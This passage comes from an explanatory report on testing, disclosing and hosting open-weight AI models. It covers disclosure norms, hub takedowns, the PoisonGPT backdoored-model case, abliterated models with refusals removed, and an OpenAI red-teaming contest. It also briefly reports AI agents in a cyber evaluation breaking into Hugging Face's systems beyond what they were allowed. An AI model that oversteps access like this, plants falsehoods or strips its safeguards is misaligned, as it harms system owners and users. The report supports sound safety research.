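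If one of the 300 answers had been dangerous, the upper bound would have been about 1.6 per cent. She would also have had proof that the failure can happen, and a suspension would not have invalidated it. Interruptions therefore do more damage to studies that try to show a model is safe than to studies that look for a single failure.

Published evaluations have the same limits. Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice through any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, but if those flaws were a random sample of similar ones, its true success rate could be as high as 7 per cent. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks in CAISI's safeguard test, which is consistent with a refusal rate of up to 26 per cent.

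The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If she sends one prompt 3,000 times, or 3,000 slight variations on it, she learns little about how the model handles other subjects. Similarly, 410 attempts at a few dozen browser flaws are less informative than attempts at 410 different flaws would be. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt she sampled, so testing with ordinary users' questions doesn't show how the model responds to a determined attacker.

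A suspension can also bias the results. If a researcher starts with mild prompts and works up to the most dangerous, the provider is likely to suspend her just as she reaches the prompts that matter most. She can reduce this problem by shuffling the prompts, so that the first 300 of 3,000, for example, are a fair sample of the whole set. Shuffling doesn't help if the provider's filter has already removed the worst answers.

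Usage caps can also keep a researcher from running a whole test on the same model. At 100 prompts a day, a test of 3,000 prompts takes 30 days, during which the provider may change the model. If she has sent only 300 prompts, she can't simply send the other 2,700 to another provider and combine the results, because the two services may not be running exactly the same model. If she runs her own copy and the power fails after 300 prompts, she can restart the next day with the same files.

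### Testing the model or the host's servers

Permission to test a model does not include permission to test the computers it runs on. A tester who asks a hosted chatbot for dangerous advice is testing the model and any filters around it. If she tries to read other customers' conversations, log in without a password or find out how much traffic the service can take before it fails, she is testing the provider's servers. Such tests are much closer to what computer-crime law forbids, and a model licence can't authorise them because the developer usually doesn't own the servers. She needs permission from the provider, perhaps through a programme for reporting security flaws.

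The distinction between testing on one's own machines and testing through a hosted service can blur when the model is an agent with access to tools, because the agent may act on other people's computers while the tester watches only its answers. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and reached some of its internal data. OpenAI later found that they were probably its own agents, taking part in a cyber evaluation.

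People who test a model's hacking skills should give it targets that they own or have permission to attack. According to Kumari, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in isolated environments rather than on live systems. AISI built simulated networks for its tests. Running the model on one's own machine doesn't remove the risk, because an agent with an internet connection can still reach other people's servers.

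A tester may also find a flaw in the host by accident. If an ordinary prompt returns what looks like another customer's message, she should stop, save only what she needs to describe the problem, and report it to the provider. Repeating the prompt to see how many messages she can collect would turn a test of the model into unauthorised access to other people's data.

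## Publishing weaknesses and the material behind them

A tester who finds a weakness can release up to four things: the written result, the prompts she used, the code that ran the test, and an altered model that shows the flaw. They differ in how much they help an attacker. An attacker who reads that fine-tuning removed a model's refusals learns little he couldn't have guessed, but if the tester uploads the fine-tuned model, he doesn't have to do any of the work.

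### Bans on publishing results

Some software licences forbid users to publish measurements of the product's performance. This ban is called a DeWitt clause, after the database researcher David DeWitt. According to Databricks (2021), DeWitt published a study in 1982 in which Oracle's database performed poorly, and Oracle's Larry Ellison then had the company ban users from publishing benchmarks. DeWitt told eWeek that Ellison also rang the head of his department and demanded that the university fire him. The university kept him. Other database companies soon adopted the clause, though IBM did not.

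A DeWitt clause does the most damage when the company can waive it for results it likes. Suppose ten groups measure how often a model gives dangerous advice and get rates of 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on up to 10 per cent. If the company lets them publish only rates below 4 per cent, readers see three studies averaging 2 per cent, while the average of all ten is 5.5 per cent.

At least one database company has replaced its ban on publishing benchmarks with conditions. Dicken explains in *Transparency in benchmarking* that PlanetScale now lets customers publish them if they act in good faith, use a fair method and disclose everything that others need to repeat the test. Customers must also let PlanetScale test their products and publish the results. Amazon's cloud terms had a similar condition in 2020, according to Small Datum (2020). This condition doesn't burden a university, since it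 has no competing product. PlanetScale still doesn't allow customers to publish results for beta features. An AI company with the same exception could block findings about a preview model when people most want to know about it.

A tester who downloads an open-weight model is unlikely to face a ban on publishing. Apache 2.0, the Llama 4 licence and Hugging Face's terms don't contain one.

Some AI services restrict benchmarks. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in the terms of Luma AI, which makes video generators, that forbids users to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". It also reads the terms of Fireworks AI, an inference provider, as prohibiting competitive benchmarking. That could affect a study that compares the same Llama model at several providers, like the one that found altered answers at 11 of 31 endpoints. It may not affect an academic who sells nothing,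 but she should check the clause and ask Fireworks before starting. She could instead publish results from her own copy of the model, but they wouldn't show what Fireworks' customers get.

A company can also ban the test itself, in which case publishing the results means admitting a breach. Mistral AI's terms, for instance, forbid customers from trying to discover the algorithms or weights behind its products. Joinson (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025 and found that they differed a lot in strictness and left it unclear whether some security research was allowed. These terms also affect anyone who compares an open-weight model with closed ones.

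A benchmark's owner may have its own rules. MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety tests, restricts the use of the AILuminate name and has a rule on publishing unofficial results. Testers who run those tests themselves should read these terms before naming the benchmark in a paper.

### Why nobody can recall a flaw in downloaded weights

People who find a security flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maker privately, give the maker time to fix it, and then publish. This is called coordinated disclosure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) traces 30 years of its history in computer security and proposes a version for AI models.

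Coordinated disclosure can work well for hosted models. For *Whisper Leak* (2025), researchers told 28 providers in June 2025 about a flaw that could leak information about users' conversations, and they waited until November to publish. By then OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had added defences. Some other providers had declined to act, and several never replied.

The providers could fix the flaw for every customer at once because they control the machines. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version but can't change copies people have already downloaded. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore lists open-weight models among the cases where publishing an attack is especially risky.

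A company that has built a product on a model can't protect its customers from a flaw it doesn't know about. Delaying publication helps only while somebody is using the time, for example to prepare a corrected release or add filters. After that, keeping the flaw secret mostly hurts the people who run the model, though keeping the exact method secret may still slow attackers down. So a tester can reasonably announce the flaw and its seriousness fairly soon, and withhold the method for longer or for good.

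There is sometimes little point in telling a company privately about a weakness before publishing it. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports attacks that got past the safeguards of hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with kinds of framing that other papers had already described. The researcher didn't tell the companies beforehand because the attacks revealed no new technical flaw.

Flaws in ordinary software often receive a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone check whether they have fixed the same problem. CVE numbers suit trained models poorly. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) points out that a model's flaw can't be traced to particular lines of code, so a number wouldn't tell the developer what to change. It also warns that researchers might share fewer models if they thought a number reflected badly on them. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* counted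 only two CVE numbers for machine-learning systems in 2024 and proposed a separate list for flaws in models. Even without such a list, a tester can identify the affected model precisely by giving the commit hash and file hashes she recorded when she downloaded it.

### Whom to tell

Several groups besides the developer can act on a report.

| Who | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
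| The developer | Release a corrected version, warn users or withdraw the model | Change copies that people have downloaded |
| Makers of derivative models | Test whether their versions share the flaw, and rebuild them | Act before they hear of the flaw |
| The hub | Ask the uploader to gate the model, or disable the repository | Reach copies stored elsewhere |
| Inference providers, and companies with products built on the model | Add filters or change models, which protects their customers quickly | Protect people who run their own copies |
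| Developers of other models that the same attack affects | Fix the flaw on their own servers, if their models are closed | Fix copies of an open-weight model |

A tester who can send only a few letters should put the companies that run the model for many customers near the top of her list, because they can protect the most people soonest.

Derivative models are the most difficult. They often inherit the original's flaws, but further training can weaken a flaw or make it worse, so a researcher can't tell which derivatives are affected without testing each one. A popular model may have far too many derivatives for that. The researcher could search the hub for models whose cards name the original, test the most downloaded ones, and write to their makers.

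To help people report flaws, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Four, run by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, take reports only about the company's own products. The other eight take reports about any AI system, so they are useful when a model's uploader is a hobbyist with no reporting form. Only three of the 12 let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and researchers said they often had to enter much the same information in several forms. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

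Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a tool for writing one report about a flaw and sending it to many recipients. The reporter first answers whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, whether it has already caused harm, and whether someone could exploit it. If it involves such material, the tool stops and shows where to report it. Otherwise the reporter fills in at least six fields, and the tool produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. She can download the report and send it herself, or pick from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases and have the tool send it. FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw, from racist answers to a leaked password, following a 2025 paper by several of the same researchers.

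The tool doesn't solve the problem of flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning, which Longpre and colleagues leave for future work. They consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws, but they haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or quicker fixes. One of the lead authors works at Hugging Face, which would receive some of the reports and so has an interest in the tool.

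### A report that everyone can read

A tester could easily disclose a flaw by accident on Hugging Face. To use the "Report the repository" option, the tester enters a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the site then opens a public discussion. Only reports about comments go to the company's moderators for review.

A researcher who includes the prompt that defeats a model's safeguards in her report makes that prompt public. The prompt may also break the hosting platform's rules, because the content policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, applies to reports too. An example of the model's worst answer could count as harmful content even if she posted it as evidence.

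A researcher who finds a sensitive flaw should look for a private address for the developer or use a reporting system such as FLARE-AI. If she can't find a private address, she can open a discussion saying only that she has found a safety problem and needs a private contact. Attackers who read it will learn that a flaw exists, but not where to look for it.

A public report is the better choice when a repository is dangerous to download. In May 2026 a repository on Hugging Face imitated one of OpenAI's and installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. According to Heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, it reached the top of the hub's trending list within 18 hours and recorded more than 240,000 downloads. Anyone who noticed it early would have helped people most by posting a warning on its page, since the attackers already knew about the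 malware.

### How many of the prompts to publish

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends deciding case by case what to publish, instead of publishing everything by default. The decision depends mainly on whether the material only documents a weakness or makes it much easier to exploit. Public reports may include overall results, the versions tested, broad types of attack, the scoring method, the uncertainty and examples with the dangerous details removed.

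*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) divides its material into two sets. The public set contains the test procedure, the scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts. The restricted set, which only peer reviewers and the affected companies can see, contains the full transcripts and the key that shows which provider each model belongs to. Keeping the key private protects the companies' reputations much more than it protects their users.

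*ADVERSA* and its code repository omit the successful prompts, which are offered to researchers who ask. Summaries of two of the test objectives are available only to "verified AI safety researchers".

A tester who withholds prompts can refuse them to the people most likely to find mistakes in her work, much as a developer can when it approves access by hand. She should therefore say in the paper who can have the prompts and how to apply. She can also publish the SHA-256 hash of the withheld file, so anyone who receives it later can check that she hasn't changed it.

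A tester who measures how often a model gets ordinary medical questions wrong has much less reason to withhold the questions, since they don't help an attacker. But if she publishes them all, a developer may train its next model on them, deliberately or not, and the model could then score well from memory. She could publish most of the questions and keep the rest for later tests.

### The ban on malicious code

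Researchers often publish prompts and altered models on a hub, where the hub's content policy applies. According to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, Hugging Face's policy restricts "content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", such as malware, trojans and viruses. The malicious code clause has no exception for research, and ConductAtlas also quotes a line that makes restricted content "subject to immediate action".

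The hub needs such a rule because some model files can run code on the computer that opens them. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes models on Hugging Face that security checks had flagged for this. About half could hijack objects on a user's device, and about a fifth opened a connection that might let an attacker control it remotely. One of them, called goober2, apparently came from a South Korean research network, so its makers may have been security researchers, but the file was still a risk to anyone who opened it without knowing what it did.

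Those files transmit malicious code. The word "generate" is harder to interpret. GLM-5.2, which CAISI downloaded from Hugging Face, wrote attack code in CAISI's tests. If the clause covered every model able to write malware, Hugging Face would have to remove many of its best programming models. "Attempts" suggests that Hugging Face is concerned with the content's purpose, but the company doesn't say so in the clause.

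On that reading, this clause usually doesn't apply to a dataset of attack prompts, because the prompts are text that does nothing until someone gives it to a model. A prompt that asks for hate speech doesn't involve malicious code, although the policy's separate rules on harmful content and hate speech could apply to it. The tester takes more of a risk if the dataset also includes model answers that are working malware, because anyone who downloads it also gets the malware. She can replace those answers with a label such as "complied" or "refused".

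Whether Hugging Face's clause on malicious code covers a model trained to misbehave depends on the misbehaviour. Some of the 56 Llama versions that Sheshadri and colleagues built for *AuditBench* flatter the user, which does not involve malicious code. But a researcher might train a programming model to add a security hole whenever a secret phrase appears, so that others can practise detecting it. That model is meant to generate malicious code, so Hugging Face could remove it under the plain words of the clause.

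She could gate the model and describe the hidden behaviour at the top of the model card, which would make accidental use less likely and show that she isn't trying to deceive anyone. Neither step would give her the right to keep the model online. If other researchers will depend on it, she should ask Hugging Face before she uploads it.

### PoisonGPT

In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security uploaded a model to Hugging Face that was designed to give a false answer. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It answered other questions much as before. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard test for toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so a hub that screened models with that test would not have detected the change.

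Mithril uploaded the model under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page had a notice that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but the notice didn't mention the false answer. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't mentioned the upload.

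Hugging Face disabled the repository after more than 40 downloads. It had updated its content policy weeks earlier (*Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023). Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Vice that "intentionally deceptive content" broke the policy. She did not mention malicious code, and that clause would have fit poorly because the problem was a wrong answer about the moon landing, not code.

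Huynh and Hardouin write instead that Hugging Face disabled the repository because the two had publicly admitted the model was malicious. In the same note, they tell readers who want to test the model to get it from Mithril's own account.

That copy, Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B* (2023), dates from 2 July 2023 and was still online more than two years later. This is fairly weak support for Hugging Face's explanation. A ban on models with planted falsehoods should have covered both copies, but perhaps nobody reported this one. Its files don't include a model card, so a visitor who hasn't read the blog post gets even less warning than on the page that Hugging Face disabled.

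Mithril's own copy shows, without the lookalike name, that standard tests miss a planted falsehood. Mithril needed the name only to show that people would download a fake by mistake, and it showed very little on this point. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, thought most people who downloaded the model knew what it was. Mithril was also preparing to sell a tool for proving where a model comes from, so it had a commercial reason to make the danger look large.

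Still, the fake OpenAI repository showed in 2026 that the danger was real. Researchers who want to measure it can avoid Mithril's mistakes by asking the hub first, using a name that doesn't belong to anyone else, and describing the planted behaviour on the model's page. Huynh himself told Vice that more coordination would have been useful.

### GitHub's rule for security research

Testers often publish their code on GitHub, which has a more detailed rule for this kind of material. In March 2021 GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft Exchange, an email server that criminals were then attacking. Microsoft owns GitHub, and security researchers complained that Microsoft was suppressing research into flaws in its own product. GitHub asked for comments on a new rule and adopted it that June.

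GitHub now explicitly allows dual-use content, which can help both defenders and attackers, including research into malware and ways of exploiting flaws. It assumes that people who post it mean well. It still forbids using the site to directly support an unlawful attack that does technical harm, for example by delivering malware to victims or controlling hijacked computers.

GitHub may restrict dual-use material in rare cases, when people are abusing it very widely and attackers are using GitHub itself to spread it. Visitors then usually have to log in to see it. GitHub removes material only as a last resort, tries to contact the owner, keeps restrictions temporary where it can, and allows appeals. It recommends, but doesn't require, that researchers label dangerous content and give a contact address.

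A researcher who posts a program for testing a model's safeguards can predict fairly well how GitHub will respond. Hugging Face's response is harder to predict because its malicious-code clause doesn't distinguish a demonstration from an attack.

Hugging Face couldn't copy GitHub's rule unchanged, though. GitHub doesn't treat npm, its service for distributing JavaScript packages, as a place for research, because people mainly use it to install and run code. Researchers study the repositories on a model hub, but other people's software also downloads models from it automatically, often without anyone reading the page. A dangerous example that would be harmless if people only read it could therefore end up inside a product.

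Hugging Face could allow clearly labelled research models if they are gated, because software can't download a gated model until a person has requested access. That would give researchers a promise close to GitHub's and still protect people who never read the model card. This policy wouldn't have protected PoisonGPT's lookalike name, and GitHub's rule on dual-use content doesn't mention false names either.

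### A contest that required publication

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, under the Apache 2.0 license with a separate usage policy. It also went further than permitting people to publish flaws. The same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it launched a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, with $500,000 in prizes for people who found new flaws in gpt-oss-20b.

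Each team could submit up to five flaws. According to *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, a listing of the event, entrants had to provide a reproducible report, describe how they found each flaw, and upload their findings as datasets on Kaggle. One entrant, Team Unit420 (2025), gave up its copyright in its work "in compliance with" the contest's guidelines. OpenAI thus required entrants to publish the kind of bad results that a DeWitt clause punishes people for publishing.

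A copy of the contest page (Sculley, Marks and Howard, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, 2025) lists ten prizes of $50,000 and judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research. It gives 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions, but was probably made before the contest closed. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) later reported over 5,900 participants and a ranking of more than 600. By either count, far more people signed up than submitted results.

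The contest's rules conflict with the advice to decide case by case what to publish. Entrants had to release enough detail for others to repeat their attacks on a model that OpenAI could no longer recall. That requirement is easier to defend for gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, than it would be for a model nearly as good at hacking as the best closed ones. Publication also let every other developer check its own models for the same flaws, which a private report to OpenAI would not have done.

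Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that the prizes were for "novel" flaws. A team that confirmed a known and serious flaw therefore had little to gain by entering. The limit of five flaws also encouraged teams to submit their most striking failures instead of measuring how often the model fails. Team Unit420 reported 43 flaws and chose five to enter.

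The entrants were not strictly independent either, since OpenAI set the task, supplied some of the judges and paid the winners. But anyone could download the same model and publish whatever they found without entering the contest.

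## When a hub removes a model

Developers sometimes withdraw their own models, but a hub can also remove one against the uploader's wishes. Such removals make earlier results harder to check. They can also mislead people who study the hub later, because the models that behave worst are likely to be removed first.

### Grounds for removal

Some removals begin with a copyright complaint. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website is generally not liable for infringing material that its users upload if it promptly removes the material after a valid notice from the copyright owner. A publisher might send such a notice about a dataset that contains its novels. Hugging Face posts the notices it receives in a public repository, where a tester can look for an explanation when a model or dataset disappears.

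Hugging Face's content policy restricts malicious code, sexual material involving minors, sexual content made without consent, deliberately deceptive content, and content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems", as ConductAtlas quotes it. Hugging Face can also act on content that fits none of the policy's listed categories.

A hub may remove a repository if the uploader broke the licence of the model she started from. For example, Meta might complain to Hugging Face about an uploader who trained a Llama model further and posted the result without Meta's licence. If Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright probably doesn't protect weights, the complaint would be weak as a copyright notice, but Hugging Face could still remove the model under its own terms.

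A court or regulator can also order a hub to remove a model. The hub then has little choice, although it may be able to block the model in one country and leave it online elsewhere.

Gorwa and Veale compared incidents on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found models unusually hard to moderate. A moderator can watch a video and decide whether it breaks the rules. A model may contain forbidden content, such as memorised text, but it is also an open-ended tool whose output depends largely on the user. Two moderators could therefore prompt the same model differently and reach opposite decisions.

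### From a report to a closed account

When a user reports a repository, Hugging Face asks the owner to make a reasonable effort to deal with the complaint. The owner might resolve it by correcting the model card or replacing a file. If users flag a model as high-risk, the company considers stronger measures. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes a later list from the content policy, which adds warning tags and action against the uploader's account.

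| Step | What changes | What it means for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A public discussion opens on the model's page | She can still download the model, and knows that it may not stay online |
| Lower ranking | The model becomes less visible in the trending list and in feeds | She can find it by name, but may miss it if she picks models from those lists |
| "Not For All Audiences" tag | Visitors see a warning before the page opens | She can click through it |
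| Request to gate the model | If the owner agrees, visitors must accept conditions or wait for approval | The owner learns who she is and may be able to refuse her |
| Request to make it private | If the owner agrees, the public page disappears | She needs the owner's help to get the files |
| Disabling or removal | Hugging Face blocks access to the repository | She needs somebody else's copy |
| Account suspension or termination | The uploader loses access to all their repositories | Other models by the same uploader may go too |

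Hugging Face doesn't have to take these steps in order. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", and ConductAtlas points out that the policy sets no notice period and no criteria for moving from a mild measure to a severe one. A tester should therefore download a model as soon as she sees a serious report about it.

### How an uploader can appeal

How an uploader can appeal depends on why the model was removed. ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process* quotes Hugging Face's procedure for copyright complaints. Hugging Face checks that a takedown notice meets the legal requirements and isn't abusive, then tells the uploader and disables the content. An uploader who thinks this was a mistake can send a counter-notice, which Hugging Face also checks and forwards to the person who complained. If that person doesn't go to court within 14 US business days, Hugging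 Face may restore the content.

Fourteen business days is nearly three weeks, and Hugging Face sets no deadline for its own part of the process, so even a baseless complaint could keep a model offline for a month. In the counter-notice, US law requires the uploader to give her name and address, declare under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake, and accept the authority of a US federal court. Testers who publish under a pseudonym may prefer to lose the repository rather than reveal their identity. Because the counter-notice must come from the uploader, it isn't available to testers who were only using someone else's model.

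A user who disagrees with a decision under Hugging Face's content policy can email a complaint, with arguments and evidence, to the company's legal address. The company promises to review the complaint diligently and respond, but sets no deadline. A researcher whose altered model was removed could explain what she was testing, show that the model card described the danger, and offer to gate the files.

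Users in the European Union have stronger rights under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. ConductAtlas notes that a platform that removes content must give its reasons and offer an effective way to complain. If the complaint fails, the uploader can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court settlement body. ConductAtlas' *DSA Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement for EU Users* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's promise to take part in such disputes "in good faith". The settlement body's decisions aren't binding, so Hugging Face could lose and still refuse to restore the model.

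This procedure may also help someone who wants a model removed. Google tells users of its own services that they may be able to challenge its refusal to act on a report. A tester in the EU could try the same if Hugging Face doesn't act on their report of a dangerous model.

### GPT-4chan and the singing Xi Jinping

When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, a model trained on hateful posts, in 2022, the platform had no content policy that fitted the case. The model's creator, Kilcher, therefore could not have known beforehand which rule he was breaking. But anyone could read the arguments on the model's discussion page, while in some later cases outsiders could see less.

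On 15 June 2023, Hugging Face announced a revised policy based on consent, which it said meant users' consent to what they see and to how other people represent their identities.

Hugging Face removed models that imitated the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. Gorwa and Veale had identified two of these models, one of them named after Winnie-the-Pooh, a nickname that Xi's critics use. According to 404 Media, which reported the removals in late 2023, a Hugging Face co-founder said one of the models broke two sets of terms. Making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software, and impersonating someone without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms.

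Hugging Face was still hosting models that did essentially the same thing with the voice of Joe Biden, then the US president. The rule on impersonation should have covered those too. The company had confirmed only weeks earlier that China was blocking its site, so 404 Media asked whether it was enforcing its rules selectively. The timing suggests it might have been, but hubs often wait for complaints, and perhaps nobody had complained about the Biden models.

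The removals changed what researchers could find. A researcher who later searched the hub to learn which politicians people imitate would have found models of Biden more easily than models of Xi, and might have concluded that nobody wanted to generate songs in Xi's voice.

### Civitai and the payment companies

The largest of these removals took place on Civitai. In May 2025 the site announced it would ban models of real people, after payment processors objected to material it hosted. Users had been making sexual images of women without their consent, and most of the models imitated female celebrities. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing the models.

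Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had been collecting data from Civitai and found that it deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the change. Their spreadsheet of the deleted models lists each one's name, its old Civitai address and the SHA-256 hash of its file.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users downloaded models before the ban and uploaded them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Visitors could not tell from the page whom a model imitated. The same users had built a website where anyone could enter a model's old name, address or hash and get a link to the new copy. The reporter entered data from the researchers' spreadsheet there and found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

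That is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, although there may have been copies elsewhere. The payment companies had made the models harder to find and study without removing them from the internet. An outsider who searched Hugging Face by name would have missed nearly all of them.

Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. Its content policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent, but doesn't expressly forbid models that imitate real people. Two of the re-uploaded models, for instance, imitated Vladimir Putin, and people might want those for satire. Other models broke the policy more clearly. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens on the hub that had explicit file names and were designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities.

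### Pressure from governments

Governments have also pressed hubs to remove more models. In December 2024, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced two industry standards on the most harmful kinds of online material. According to Medianet (2024), the standards also cover "online marketplaces that offer generative AI 'models'".

eSafety (2026) sets out what such a marketplace, which it calls a model distribution platform, may have to do. It may need to ban the worst material, make users reduce the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, respond promptly to reports, and deter people from sharing such material through the service. Model distribution platforms are also a separate category in eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), which deals with material such as online pornography.

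The Australian regulator eSafety warned Hugging Face that Australians were using some of the models it hosts to make child sexual exploitation material. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, eSafety said the company had responded by changing its terms so that "all account holders" must take steps against such misuse. The duty to reduce these risks before an upload therefore seems to apply to testers in every country.

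eSafety made this public in November 2025, but the content policy that contains the duty bears the date 10 April 2025, according to ConductAtlas. Either Hugging Face made the change seven months before the regulator mentioned it, or the company edited the policy without changing the date, as it has done with its terms of service.

Hugging Face must also act when reports or its own checks reveal a breach of its policies (Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action*). Companies that ignore Australia's codes or standards risk penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, according to Digital Policy Alert. If Hugging Face removes a lawful research model by mistake, the likely result is a complaint from the researcher. A cautious company will therefore remove some models it could lawfully have kept.

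In the United States, some of the pressure has come from Congress. In a July 2026 letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face how it stops people from using Spaces, the browser-based apps it hosts, to make sexual images of real women and children. She relied on a WIRED report about tests by AI Forensics, a group that investigates technology companies.

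AI Forensics tested nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces, and seven readily undressed a picture of a clothed woman. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, 3 per cent showed signs of checking the images they produced, and none checked what users asked for or uploaded. The researchers also set up their own Spaces, which they did not advertise as sexual. Of the requests these Spaces received, 73 per cent were sexual, and nearly 7 per cent of those involved a minor.

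Hassan asked how many Spaces Hugging Face had removed and why, as it had reportedly claimed, filtering prompts or outputs across the whole platform was technically impossible. These are reasonable questions, and the tests made it possible to ask them so precisely. But part of that research depended on unmoderated Spaces that looked like ordinary image editors. If the company responded by removing every image editor without a filter, it might also remove the next group's experiment, unless the researchers had told the company in advance.

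### The GLM-5.3 model sold as an attack tool

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model whose hacking ability had worried Anthropic and the US government. The uploader had removed the model's refusals and advertised it in its name as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that many similar models were still online in November.

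One of these, also an abliterated GLM-5.3, came from the same uploader, but its name didn't mention attacks, and visitors had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claimed it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Another person's version of GLM-5.3 was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed to have tested it by having it write ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

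Perhaps the company removes abliterated models only when the uploader presents them as weapons. That would fit its policy, which restricts content "designed" to break into systems. This explanation wouldn't account for why the other version remained, though perhaps nobody had reported it.

A rule for removing models based on how they are advertised would be easy to evade, since an uploader could delete two words from the name and post the same weights again. It would also make model cards less useful to testers, because uploaders would learn not to state plainly what their models are for.

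### The dispute over abliterated models

By July 2026, uploaders had tagged more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face as abliterated, uncensored or something similar, according to Stokel-Walker. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 and reported 22 million downloads of them in 30 days. The download count probably far exceeds the number of users, since software often downloads the same model repeatedly.

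Critics object mainly to the scale of distribution. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves. But he thought offering the finished model to everybody was different, and called the hub "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, complained that anyone could now get nearly the best AI capabilities with no guardrails. His company sells protection against cyberattacks, so he has a commercial interest in the warning.

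Attackers are using AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the security firm Sysdig had documented what it considered the first fully autonomous ransomware attack. A later version of the ransomware targeted trained AI models on company networks, and such models are expensive to replace. Fortune's account doesn't connect the attacks with abliterated models, so the attacks are evidence of the danger but not of how much banning abliterated models would reduce it.

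Defenders of these models reply that removing refusals doesn't make a model malicious. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, calls them "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that an altered model is "an answering machine". Some users are professionals. Hugging Face's *World Wide Technology Cyber Range* shows that a training centre for security staff has published an abliterated version of a Qwen model on the hub. Such a centre may well need a model that will write attacks so that it can teach people to stop them.

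Hugging Face's trouble with refusals after the July break-in only partly supports this argument, because GLM-5.2, the model it turned to, was an ordinary open-weight model, not an abliterated one. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's hacking ability can help defenders, but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do.

Researchers need altered models for a different reason. A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, tested how models respond to requests that would help violent extremists and noted that abliterated models can behave quite differently from the originals. A government therefore can't learn what a terrorist would get from the altered version by testing the original.

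The same study measured "uplift", the difference between what a model provides and what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources. This comparison also applies to altered uploads, which do the most harm when the original refuses reliably and people who want the forbidden answers can't easily alter it themselves. GLM-5.3 is a poor example because simple techniques already got past its safeguards in most of Anthropic's tests. An attacker gained some convenience from the abliterated version but could have got much of the same help from the original.

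That weakens the case for removing altered versions of GLM-5.3 in particular, but not the case against altering a model with strong safeguards and offering it to millions of people. Research doesn't require such wide distribution, since a few hundred researchers could get the files by requesting access. The remaining GLM-5.3 model requires such a request, but this may do little to limit distribution if approval is automatic.

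Andrew Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether Hugging Face should host abliterated models. In 2024 he and his colleagues published research on how refusal works inside a model, which helped explain why safety training is fragile but also laid the scientific foundation for abliteration.

### How removals distort a later survey

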